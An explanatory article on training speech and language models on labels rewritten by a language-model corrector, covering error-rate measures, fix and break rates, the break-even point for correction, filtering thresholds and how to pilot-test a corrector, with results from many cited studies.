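# Training on transcripts corrected by another language model: reliability, remaining errors and filtering thresholds

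## What it means to train on machine-corrected transcripts

Machine-corrected transcripts can serve as training data when writing out the right answers by hand would cost too much. One model produces a transcript, a language model corrects it, and a third model (or the first one again) learns from the corrected text as though a person had written it. A *transcript* here means either the text of recorded speech or a record of a language model's answers in a conversation or its actions as an agent, when it works through tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The cleanest measurements come from speech, because a person can listen to the recording and write down what the speaker said.

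### One sentence, from recording to training data

*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed "seizure" as "see you soon" in English medical dictation. If a doctor dictated "the patient had a seizure last night", the same error would produce "the patient had a see you soon last night".

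The *source model* is the recogniser whose transcript needs correcting. The *student* is the model that will learn from the corrected transcript, and it may be the source model itself. If the student learned from the recogniser's uncorrected line, that line would be a *pseudo-label*, a training label that a model produced instead of a person. A *reference label* is one that a person made or checked and that everyone treats as correct.

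The usual measure of the distance between a transcript and its reference is the *word error rate* (WER). Align the two texts, count the substituted words (S), the missing words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In the doctor's sentence, "seizure" became "see", which is one substitution, and the extra words "you" and "soon" are two insertions. The reference has seven words, so the WER is (1 + 0 + 2) / 7, or 43%. Insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator, so a transcript with many extra words can score above 100%. The *character error rate* (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Changing "seizure" to "see you soon" takes nine character edits, and the reference has 36 characters including spaces, so the CER is 9 / 36, or 25%.

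The *corrector*, the language model that rewrites transcripts, then receives the line. If all goes well, it restores "seizure", and the result is a *corrected label*. In the experiment by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made this repair when it had both the recording and the text. When it had only the text and was told not to add or delete words, it left "see you soon" in place. It also introduced an error without the recording, changing "loss of hair" in its own correct draft to "loss of hearing".

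Two rates keep these outcomes apart. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong labels that the corrector makes right, and the *break rate* is the share of right labels that it makes wrong. (Kudryavtsev and colleagues use a looser fix rate, which also counts a line that has lost only some of its errors.)

The corrected transcripts are then filtered. No reference labels are available at this stage, so the filter uses another score, commonly the *edit size*, which is the WER or CER between the transcripts before and after correction. The *filtering threshold* is the score that separates kept examples from discarded ones, and *coverage* is the share of examples kept.

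*LESS* (Ding and Qian, 2025), a speech-training recipe from NVIDIA, sets the threshold at an edit size of 10%. Restoring "seizure" substitutes one word and deletes two from a nine-word line, an edit size of 33%, so this rule would discard a perfect repair. Changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" alters one word in three, which is also 33%, but discarding that line would be correct. If the doctor's three garbled words had been in a fifty-word passage, the same repair would have scored 6% and passed. Edit size measures how much the corrector changed and doesn't show whether the change improved the transcript.

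Some pipelines fall back on the original line instead of discarding the example. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) processed about 1.06 million hours of speech in 25 European languages and kept 643,000 (61%). Its corrector mainly restored punctuation and capital letters, and wherever the corrected text differed from Whisper's by more than 5% CER, the pipeline kept Whisper's version. That rule is sensible for a corrector with such a small job, but applied to the doctor's sentence, it would put "see you soon" into the training set.

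Finally, the student trains on the labels that remain. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in a label, right or wrong, so the student learns the errors too. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on uncorrected Whisper labels for 54 hours of banking calls, and the student reproduced nearly 100% of the labels' wrong words verbatim. Across four sizes of Whisper, each extra point of WER in the labels added an average of 1.31 points to the student's WER.

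Ding and Qian ran the whole process on Mandarin. They fine-tuned Whisper on about 180 hours of hand-transcribed speech and used it to transcribe 1,590 hours of YouTube audio. They had the language model Yi-Large correct the transcripts, filtered them by the size of the edits, and trained Whisper again on the remaining transcripts and the original 180 hours. On a test set of meeting recordings, WER was 17.7% before training on any YouTube audio, 15.9% with raw pseudo-labels and 15.0% with corrected and filtered ones. Two more rounds reduced it to 13.9%. On two other test sets, where WER was already 2.9% and 5.3%, it barely changed.

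### The same steps for a chatbot's answer

Someone asks a chatbot when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The chatbot replies, "It arrives at 11:15." A corrector reads the question and the reply and changes the time to 11:05. A filter then keeps or drops the corrected answer, and a student model trains on it if it is kept. The doctor's sentence went through the same steps.

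Word error rate (WER) works for speech transcripts because a spoken sentence has close to one correct text, but an answer can be correct in many different wordings. If the reference answer is "It arrives at 11:05", the wrong answer "It arrives at 11:15" differs in one word of four, a WER of 25%. "Five past eleven" is correct but has a WER of 100%.

Correct transcripts of the same recording are nearly identical, but they can differ in how they write compounds and numbers. In the medical recordings that Kudryavtsev and colleagues used, 77 of the 182 words counted as insertions in Gemini's draft were halves of compounds, such as "post operative" where the reference has "postoperative". In police radio, a recogniser may write a numeric code as "10-4", "104" or "ten four". Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, had to convert such variants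 to a single form to get meaningful error rates. Such conversions solve most of the problem in speech. They help much less with translation, where, as Ding and Qian note, one input can have several valid outputs, and they are useless for a chatbot's advice.

A rule for success, applied in the same way before and after correction, replaces the reference text. For example, the number must match a known answer, or the program must pass its tests. The definitions of fix rate and break rate stay the same. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave Llama 3.2 (a small open model) 500 arithmetic problems, then had it solve them again while showing it a worked solution from another model, Mistral. Of the 81 answers that were wrong at first, 32 became right, a fix rate of 40%. Of the 419 that were right at first, 114 became wrong, a break rate of 27%. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

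With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Nobody trained a student in this experiment, but a student trained on Llama's revised answers would have had worse labels than one trained on its unaided answers. The rates at which wrong answers are fixed and right ones are broken depend on the pairing of models and tasks, and the net effect also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

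If a success rule checks only the final number, the working above it goes into the training set unexamined, and the student learns that too. The problem is worse with agents, since a long record can end in success even if it includes several steps that nobody would want a student to copy.

### Where the method comes from

*Self-training*, in which a model learns from its own labels, is one of the oldest ways to use unlabelled data; H. Scudder analysed a version of it in 1965. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the standard loop in *Self-Training*. A classifier trained on the labelled examples labels the unlabelled examples it is most confident about, and is then retrained with those added to the training set. This repeats until no unlabelled examples are left or none qualifies. The selection matters because the classifier's own labels can otherwise add no new information. Amini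 and colleagues point out that if it labelled everything in the first round, retraining would not change its performance.

A separate language model can add knowledge to the labels that the recogniser lacks. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019) started with a recogniser trained on 100 hours of read speech and used it to label 360 hours more. The recogniser alone produced labels with a WER of 14.45%. When a language model trained on the text of books helped choose among the recogniser's candidate transcripts, label WER fell to 8.25%, and the student's WER on clean development recordings fell from 12.27% to 9.55%. This method is a direct precursor of the corrector, but its language model could only choose among transcripts the recogniser had proposed, whereas a corrector can write anything.

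Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) tested *noisy student training* in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. A teacher model labelled 300 million undistorted images. A student at least as large as the teacher then learned to reproduce those labels from distorted copies of the images, with parts of its own network switched off at random. The student became the next teacher, and the cycle ran three times. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, reached 88.4%, against 85.0% for the best earlier model of the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 2.9 of those 3.4 points to the training method and the rest to the bigger network. Ding and Qian's pipeline is noisy student training with a corrector between teacher and student.

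The "noise" in the name is added deliberately by the researchers to make the student's task harder. It does not mean errors in the labels, which are a problem for this method as for any other.

*Weak supervision* combines the outputs of many easy-to-write but fallible rules into one label. In a sentiment analysis example from *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022), one rule labels a review positive if it contains the word "good", another labels it negative if it contains "bad", and each abstains otherwise. A majority vote settles conflicts. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) improved on a majority vote by estimating each rule's accuracy from the agreements and disagreements among the rules, without reference labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a working system, and in *Language Models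 in the Loop* (2022) some of the rules were prompts to a large language model.

*Data Programming* also lets the user declare that one rule "fixes" another, meaning that it typically votes only where the other has voted, disagrees with that vote, and is right. An ideal corrector would behave this way, but a real one also disagrees with correct labels, so describing it requires a break rate.

### Why correct when a filter could discard

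*ReHear* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that discarding low-confidence transcripts also discards the audio that went with them. That audio is unlikely to be a random sample. Xie and colleagues removed images on which their teacher model had low confidence because such images were usually unlike the ones it had been trained on. This suited their purpose, but someone adapting a recogniser to police radio or an unfamiliar accent needs the material that is unlike the old training data.

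Chaparala and colleagues show how much audio a filter can discard. They had hand-made transcripts of their Baltimore police recordings, so they could build a perfect filter that dropped every pseudo-label with a WER above 20%. It kept 5.6 of 23.7 hours. The student trained on those hours beat the students from every realistic filter, with a test WER of 32.8% against 36.1% before training, so clean labels are valuable even in small amounts. But the filter discarded over three quarters of the audio, the part on which the recogniser had done worst. Without the hand-made transcripts, a threshold on the recogniser's own confidence removed less than a tenth of an hour from a set whose labels had a WER of 39%.

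The *ReHear* experiments compared filtering with correction on company earnings calls and meetings. On all four test sets, a student model trained on strictly filtered pseudo-labels did worse than one trained only on the small hand-labelled set, while one trained on corrected labels did better. On one set of earnings calls, the word error rates were 7.6% with filtered labels, 6.8% with the hand-labelled set alone and 6.3% with corrected labels. The comparison is somewhat biased towards correction, because the corrector was a second model that took the audio as input and had been trained on the hand-labelled examples, while filtering used no such model.

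Kumar and colleagues changed the training rather than the labels. They had the student write several transcripts of each recording and rewarded those that were closer to the pseudo-label than the others. A wrong word in the label is then reinforced only if the student also produces it, which was uncommon. With labels from the largest Whisper model, the student's WER was 12.2%, against 17.2% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels. They did not try corrected labels, so how much a corrector would add is unknown.

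Correction can make errors harder to see. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that GPT-4 changed a garbled request to open the language app Duolingo into "open gym NBA". A person skimming the data would have caught the garbled version but might well accept the new one.

Correctors leave other errors in place. *PMF-CEC* (2025) gives the example of the rare name "Tsavo", which recognisers frequently write as "savo", a more common word with the same pronunciation. One of the correctors in that test missed the name even with "Tsavo" in its prompt. This is a *systematic error*, one that recurs on the same kind of input. It trains the student towards the same wrong output every time, whereas random errors pull it in different directions.

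Anyone who plans to train on corrected transcripts needs to answer three questions about their own data. Does correction improve the labels overall, counting the lines it broke as well as those it fixed? Which errors remain, and do they recur on the same inputs? How strict should the filtering threshold be, given that a strict one discards good corrections along with bad ones?

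## Testing the corrector before using its labels

If most of a dataset's labels are already correct, a corrector can add more errors than it removes, even when the share of wrong labels it fixes is much larger than the share of correct labels it makes wrong.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of labels that are right before correction, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Of the right labels, a share 1 − b stays right. Of the wrong ones, a share f becomes right. The share of right labels after correction is therefore

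p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Correction helps only if this is larger than p, which means that the labels gained, (1 − p)f, must outnumber the labels lost, pb. Solving for p gives

p < f / (f + b)

A corrector that fixes 40% of wrong labels and breaks 5% of right ones raises the share of right labels only if that share starts below about 89% (0.40 / 0.45). If 60% of the labels start out right, 57% stay right and another 16% become right, for a total of 73%. If 90% start out right, 85.5% stay right and 4% become right, so the total falls to 89.5%.

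Real models come close to these numbers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models answer benchmark questions and then revise their answers. Llama 3.1 70B initially got 89.3% of a set of yes/no reading questions right. Its revision fixed 35% of the wrong answers and broke 5.4% of the right ones. Break-even at those rates is 87%, so its accuracy fell to 88.2%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers on school mathematics problems, but it broke 19.1% of the right ones. Its accuracy still rose from 17.4% to 43.0% because it had few right answers to break.

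The more labels are already right, the higher a corrector's fix rate must be relative to its break rate to improve them overall. Reitich points out that the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate when 75% of labels are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are. At 95%, even a corrector that fixed every wrong label would make the labels worse overall if it broke more than 1 in 19 of the right ones.

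A fixed corrector can therefore become harmful as the source model improves. This matters when training takes several rounds, as in Ding and Qian's pipeline, where each student becomes the next source model. The fix rate may also fall, because a better source model tends to leave harder errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors. If the fix rate in the example dropped from 40% to 20%, break-even would drop from 89% to 80%.

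Whether a corrector helps also depends on the kind of errors the recogniser makes. In *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B lowered the WER of off-the-shelf Whisper on children's speech, but not that of fine-tuned Whisper. It helped another fine-tuned recogniser, WavLM, which still made spelling errors that a language model can repair from text.

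### Early trials on speech

In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Code-Switching ASR with Large Language Model Filter*, Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested their corrector before training on its output. They took 4,000 recordings with known transcripts, half in Mandarin and half in English, and had GPT-4o correct a speech recogniser's transcripts of them without access to the audio. The share of fully correct lines rose from 18.8% to 26.6%. Including lines that were only partly corrected, 37.6% became more accurate, and about 19% became less accurate.

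The paper's text describes the 26.6% as the share of lines that the language model can correct, but its table gives it as the share with no errors after correction, which includes lines that were already perfect. The net gain in perfect lines was 7.8 percentage points. These totals are consistent with a wide range of fix and break rates. GPT-4o fixed 9.6% of the flawed lines if it broke no perfect ones, and 32.8% if it broke every perfect one.

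Xi and colleagues found that corrections worked on nearly right lines and failed on badly garbled ones. In one of their two examples, the recogniser wrote "blas could be heard in different sections" and GPT-4o restored "blasts", which made the line perfect. In the other, the speaker said the title of a Chinese television series, 新水浒传, and the recogniser produced 心水 or dry, with one character out of four right. GPT-4o turned this into 心想事成, a common good-luck phrase, and lost the one correct character. Their explanation is that a garbled line gives the language model misleading context. (They went on to keep only lines with small edits for training.)

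A corrector is thus most useful on lines with one or two errors. It can only harm lines that are already correct, so in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures and prompting*, Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid sending it those. They averaged Whisper's confidence over each sentence and sent the corrector only sentences whose average fell below a threshold. On audiobook recordings, the best threshold was 0.95 for both Whisper Tiny and Whisper Medium, while Large V3, the largest of the three models, was not sensitive to the threshold.

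With that threshold, GPT-3.5 lowered Tiny's WER on the easier test set from 8.13% to 6.56% and Medium's from 4.27% to 3.71%, but raised Large V3's slightly, from 2.78% to 2.83%. GPT-4 corrected Tiny's transcripts better than GPT-3.5 did, but raised Large V3's WER more, to 3.13%. The threshold gave limited protection because it still sent 48% of Large V3's lines and 94.5% of Tiny's to the corrector.

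In *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 beat a purpose-trained corrector on the output of one recogniser but did not improve Whisper's transcripts of TED talks.

### Newer correctors on speech

GPT-5.1 did much better on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026), it was given the recogniser's five best guesses at each sentence, and its corrections lowered WER on a public test set from 13.5% to 8.9%. GPT-5.1 might have seen those sentences in training, since many came from Wikipedia and other public text. To rule this out, the researchers recorded 811 readings of unpublished sentences, some from a storybook with no electronic version online and others written for the study by a native speaker.

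On the unpublished text, GPT-5.1 reduced WER from 21.1% to 13.8%, improving 54.9% of the lines and making 7.5% worse. It fixed 1,129 individual errors, left 1,498 and introduced 222, or about one new error for every five it fixed. These recordings favoured the corrector because the recogniser made many errors on them. The corrector's capability also mattered. On the public set, the small open model Qwen3-8B raised WER with every prompt the researchers tried.

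Other recent results are worse. When Kudryavtsev and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the text, it broke between 4.0% and 18.1% of the right lines from a separate recogniser, depending on the recordings. With its own drafts, it broke between 12.8% and 31.9%, although the prompt told it to leave a fragment unchanged if unsure. (Adding the audio reduced this to between 1.0% and 2.6%.)

The highest of those rates came from synthetic Russian speech, where 79% of Gemini's drafts were already perfect. Gemini's fix rate on its own drafts never exceeded 27.8%, even under the researchers' looser definition, so break-even was at most 47%. As the formula predicts, correction made the transcripts worse, raising WER from 2.4% to 5.2%.

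Average WER can hide this kind of damage. Kudryavtsev and colleagues split each change in WER into three parts, with N again the number of words in the reference:

reduction in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / N

On the medical dictation, text-only correction of Gemini's drafts lowered WER by 0.88 points. Removing insertions alone lowered it by 1.18 points, so the other edits must have damaged more words than they repaired. Most of the removed insertions were halves of split compounds, so removing them only corrected spelling. The break rates also include lines where only the spelling changed, so they overstate the harm to meaning.

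The formula misses edits that replace one wrong word with another, even when the new error is more dangerous. Whisper transcribed the drug name "oxiconazole" as "oxyconosol", and Gemini changed it to "oxycontin", a real but different drug. WER stayed the same because the word was wrong both before and after the edit.

A corrector that seldom edits can still make transcripts worse. Voxtral, an open-weight model, improved only 1.5% to 3.8% of its own flawed drafts without audio. On lines from the separate recognisers, its text-only corrections raised the word error rate (WER) on all three sets of recordings.

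### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

Many studies of reasoning use a strict test, in which a model sees the question and its own answer and revises the answer without outside feedback. Early results were mostly negative. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted models succeeded at this on general tasks. It found that models did succeed with reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few unusually suitable tasks.

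In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich notes that only nine answers were originally wrong, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues had it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, the number of right answers rose to 195. That procedure cannot make a right answer wrong, but it needs reference labels, which a training pipeline lacks.

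Newer models give mixed results. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) independently derived the same break-even rule and tested it by having models revise repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and o3-mini gained 3.4, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss all had break rates below 0.5%. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on four-option mathematics questions fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 96.8% to 96.4%.

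In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. The five models they tested improved most on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

The published counts from Zhang and from Stav and colleagues are detailed enough to compute the rates and break-even points:

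| Model and task | Right before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability puzzles (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert-level multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | 13.5% |
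| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning (Stav and colleagues) | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% | 82.3% |

On the expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed over three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, yet accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant increase. If it broke and fixed answers at the same rates on easier questions, where more answers start out right, it would make many correct labels wrong. Someone who saw only the rise in accuracy might miss this and take the model for a weak but safe corrector.

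It is also unclear how much of a gain comes from the revision itself. Tao and colleagues compared revised answers with fresh answers from the same model. On the mathematics questions, the revised answers were no better for any of the five models they tested this way, and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their gains might have come from simply asking again.

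The wording of the request changes the break rate. Zhang tried five revision prompts on 11 models with the same initial answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change broke more answers than they fixed. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, which cut its break rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

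### Finding an error and repairing it

A low fix rate can mean that the corrector fails to detect errors, or that it detects them but can't repair them. Tao and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. On the mathematics questions, models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. When models predicted a film reviewer's rating from the review text, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, and revision made every model's ratings less accurate.

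The researchers then told each model whether its mathematics answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33% of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o fixed 33%, no better than guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers, so much of the benefit of this feedback came from leaving right answers unchanged.

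More detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a repair either. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of software tool use under many constraints, gave models detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of them and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. Some evidence suggests that models can find and repair errors unaided while they are still reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models often recovered from mistakes that researchers had inserted into their working.

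A separate error-detection step can prevent much of the damage a corrector does to speech transcripts. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), simply asking DeepSeek v2 to correct Mandarin transcripts raised the character error rate from 5.1% to 53.1%, mostly because the model inserted text. Adding a step that looked for errors first lowered the rate to 8.2%, and further steps, including a final check of the answer, lowered it to 4.7%, slightly better than no correction.

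*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) used the recogniser's confidence scores to guide the corrector. On three datasets, the guided corrector made harmful changes to between 1.1% and 5.0% of the high-confidence lines. Without that guidance, the corrector changed a correct "what" to "what's" because "what's" was more grammatical.

These tests are harder than the conditions in most labelling pipelines, where the corrector is a different model from the source and often a stronger one. When Tao and colleagues had models revise each other's mathematics answers, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, was broadly effective, and it helped most when it was much stronger than the other model. This supports using a corrector that is clearly better at the task than the source model.

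### Running a pilot test

The test should start with a random sample of the data that needs labels. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute, because the corrector may have been trained on them and the source model may do unusually well on them. The sample should be kept out of the student's training set.

The fix rate is measured only on wrong labels, so the sample must contain enough of them. If 90% of the labels are right, 500 lines contain only about 50 wrong ones. With a true fix rate of 40%, the measured rate would then fall between about 26% and 54% in 95% of such samples. The break rate is measured on the other 450 lines, so with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would fall between about 3% and 7%.

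With those rates, 500 lines measure the net change to within about 2.6 points, too coarse to detect the half-point loss in the worked example. Measuring it to within half a point would take about 13,000 lines, and when the difference is that small, it is less work to skip correction. If only 60% of labels start out right, the expected gain is 13 points and 500 lines are plenty. Adding low-confidence lines is an easy way to find more wrong labels, as long as the final calculation weights them by their share of the full dataset.

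People then make the reference labels from the recording or the original question, without seeing the corrector's version, which could sway them. For answers, a fixed rule such as a test suite can provide the labels instead. The spelling of compounds and numbers needs to be settled at this point, or differences in style will count as fixes and breaks.

A test of the corrector should use the exact prompt and settings planned for the full dataset and record whether each example was right before and after correction. For speech, it should also count the repaired, damaged and inserted words, because a line can improve and still contain errors. Someone should read some of the changed examples as well. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that a revision may only repair an answer's format so that the scoring program can read it, which can look like a real correction. An unchanged score also needs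 checking. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision. The model explicitly chose to keep 869 of its 1,319 answers, and the software kept another 432 by default.

It also helps to run the wrong labels through the corrector again with a note that each contains an error. If the fix rate jumps, the corrector can repair errors but overlooks them, and an outside check could point it to the faulty lines. If the rate barely moves, the corrector can't repair them, and it makes more sense to discard those lines or send them to a person.

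The fix and break rates are more useful when reported separately by difficulty and by group of speakers or topics. Reitich estimated rates on arithmetic problems of mixed difficulty and used them to predict accuracy after correction. The predictions were off by 0.8 points on the same mix, but by an average of 7.1 points on problems of a single difficulty level. Using separate rates for each level reduced that average error to 3.8 points. In speech transcription, Gemini's text-only corrections to its own drafts raised WER by 1.7 points in one scientific field and by 4.0 in another.

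Accuracy percentages for small groups need caution because they can depend on only a few errors. A group of 100 lines with 90% right has about ten wrong labels, so it helps to report the counts alongside the percentages. Lines from one speaker tend to share errors, so 100 lines from two people are much weaker evidence than 100 lines from fifty.

The results apply to one combination of source model, corrector, prompt and data. When a round of training produces a new source model, the test should be repeated by transcribing the same pilot recordings with that model and running the corrector on the new transcripts. This takes little extra work because the reference labels can be reused.

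## What the corrector should be given to work from

A corrector that receives only text can estimate which sentence is likely from the recogniser's words, but it can't determine what the speaker said. If one doctor says "seizure", another says "see you soon", and the recogniser writes "see you soon" both times, the corrector can tell the two apart only by the surrounding words. If those are also identical, it gives both recordings the same label, and at least one is wrong.

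The surrounding words are often enough for the corrector to work out the right one. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 correct West Frisian transcripts, WER on the public test set was 8.9%. Always picking the best of the recogniser's five guesses would have given 9.6%, but GPT-5.1 could also write words that none of the guesses contained. In a sentence saying that only about twenty people were at an information evening, all five guesses had a wrong word in place of *mar* ("only"), and GPT-5.1 restored it. When the researchers made it choose one of the five guesses instead of writing its own version, WER was 12.1%.

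Textual context helps less with rare words, because a more common word usually looks more plausible. In the synthetic Russian science recordings that Kudryavtsev and colleagues used, Gemini's own drafts contained 69.0% of the technical terms. After text-only correction the figure fell to 66.1%; after correction with the audio, it was 69.3%. Text-only correction also nearly quadrupled the CER, which rose more steeply than the WER. This suggests that Gemini was replacing whole words instead of fixing their spelling. Such labels are bad to train on, since the student's training data may contain each rare term only a few times.

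There are exceptions. Without the recording, Gemini changed "forxa" to the correct drug name, "Forxiga". With the recording, it left the misspelling alone.

Training a text-only corrector doesn't remove the risk of invented text. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a trained corrector that added 26 words to the end of a perfect transcript.

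### Adding the recording

In *ReHear*, Liu and colleagues gave the corrector the recording along with the transcript. Whisper Large V3 was both the source model and the student. The corrector was Voxtral Mini, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts audio and text. Each round had four stages:

1. Whisper transcribed all the recordings, both a small hand-labelled set and a larger unlabelled one.
2. The corrector trained on the hand-labelled set. Its input was a recording plus Whisper's transcript, and its target was the reference label.
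3. The corrector rewrote Whisper's transcripts of the unlabelled recordings.
4. Whisper trained on the reference labels and the corrected labels together, then became the source model for the next round.

The second stage trains the corrector on the source model's own mistakes. The corrector is not used after training, so the finished student is no larger or slower than ordinary Whisper.

Liu and colleagues ran up to three rounds on each of four English datasets (the gains levelled off after about two) and repeated every experiment five times. The hand-labelled training sets contained between 10.8 and 21.8 hours of speech, and the unlabelled sets between 18.9 and 63.7 hours. Three of the datasets consist of company earnings calls, and Earnings-22 was designed to cover a wide range of international accents. The fourth, AMI, consists of unscripted meetings cut into clips that average 2.6 seconds.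 The table gives the student's average WER on test recordings:

| Training labels | Earnings-21 | Earnings-22 | SPGISpeech | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels only | 6.76% | 12.54% | 2.41% | 9.66% |
| Plus raw pseudo-labels | 8.02% | 14.02% | 2.83% | 16.52% |
| Plus rule-filtered pseudo-labels | 7.59% | 13.64% | 2.57% | 11.00% |
| Plus text-only corrections | 7.74% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
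| Plus corrections from audio and text | 6.34% | 12.01% | 2.36% | 9.45% |

On Earnings-21, text-only correction lowered WER by 0.28 points compared with raw pseudo-labels, and adding the audio lowered it by another 1.40. The student trained on text-only corrections was a full point worse than the one trained on reference labels alone, so ignoring the unlabelled recordings would have worked better than correcting them from text. The correctors' instructions differed slightly, with the text-only one told to fix typos and misspellings and the other told to transcribe the speech exactly as spoken. Both had trained on the same labelled recordings, though, so the missing audio probably explains most of the gap.

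The hand-labelled recordings reduced Whisper's word error rate more than the corrected ones did. On Earnings-21, the rate was 8.98% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on less than 11 hours of hand-labelled recordings lowered it to 6.76%, and adding the corrected recordings lowered it by another 0.42 points.

On AMI, correction mainly prevented the harm done by raw pseudo-labels, which raised WER from 9.7% to 16.5%. Filtering the raw labels kept WER to 11.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. Corrected labels beat reference labels alone by only 0.2 points, about the standard deviation between repeated runs. On the AMI recordings treated as unlabelled, which could be scored because reference labels existed, the students trained with and without corrected labels had nearly equal WERs of 10.30% and 10.26%.

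Liu and colleagues also tried two optional filters on the corrected labels, and neither helped much. The first used fixed rules, such as discarding a correction that differed from the transcript by more than 15% CER. It lowered WER by 0.19 points on Earnings-22 and 0.10 on AMI, and made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The second was a small text model trained to predict whether a correction had reduced the WER. The student did slightly worse on all four test sets with this filter than without it, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on the small labelled set. The filter also had no access to the recording, so it had to assess corrections by their plausibility, as a text-only corrector does.

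### Does an audio corrector need the transcript?

Figures from Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that a corrector that can transcribe audio itself still benefits from a transcript made by a different model. On Russian audiobooks, a separate recogniser had a WER of 7.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about 10% from the audio alone. Gemini reached 5.6% when it had both the audio and the recogniser's transcript. The combination also beat each system alone on the medical dictation and the synthetic speech.

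When Gemini corrected its own draft, adding the audio led it to damage fewer words on all three sets of recordings, but also to repair fewer. When it corrected the separate recogniser's transcript, adding the audio led it to damage fewer words and repair more. On medical dictation, the share of words it repaired rose from 2.1% to 3.3%, and its break rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that audio gives a model new evidence about another system's transcript but not about its own. They treat this as a hypothesis, partly because Voxtral Small, the other model they tested in every condition, did not follow the pattern. The instructions also differed, as the text-only prompt banned adding or deleting words, which ruled out some of the repairs Gemini made with the audio.

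A corrector given the audio can still make transcripts worse. OpenAI's GPT Audio had the recordings when it corrected the separate recognisers' transcripts, but it raised WER by more than 8 points on two of the three sets. It introduced errors into 21% of the correct lines in one of those sets and 31% in the other.

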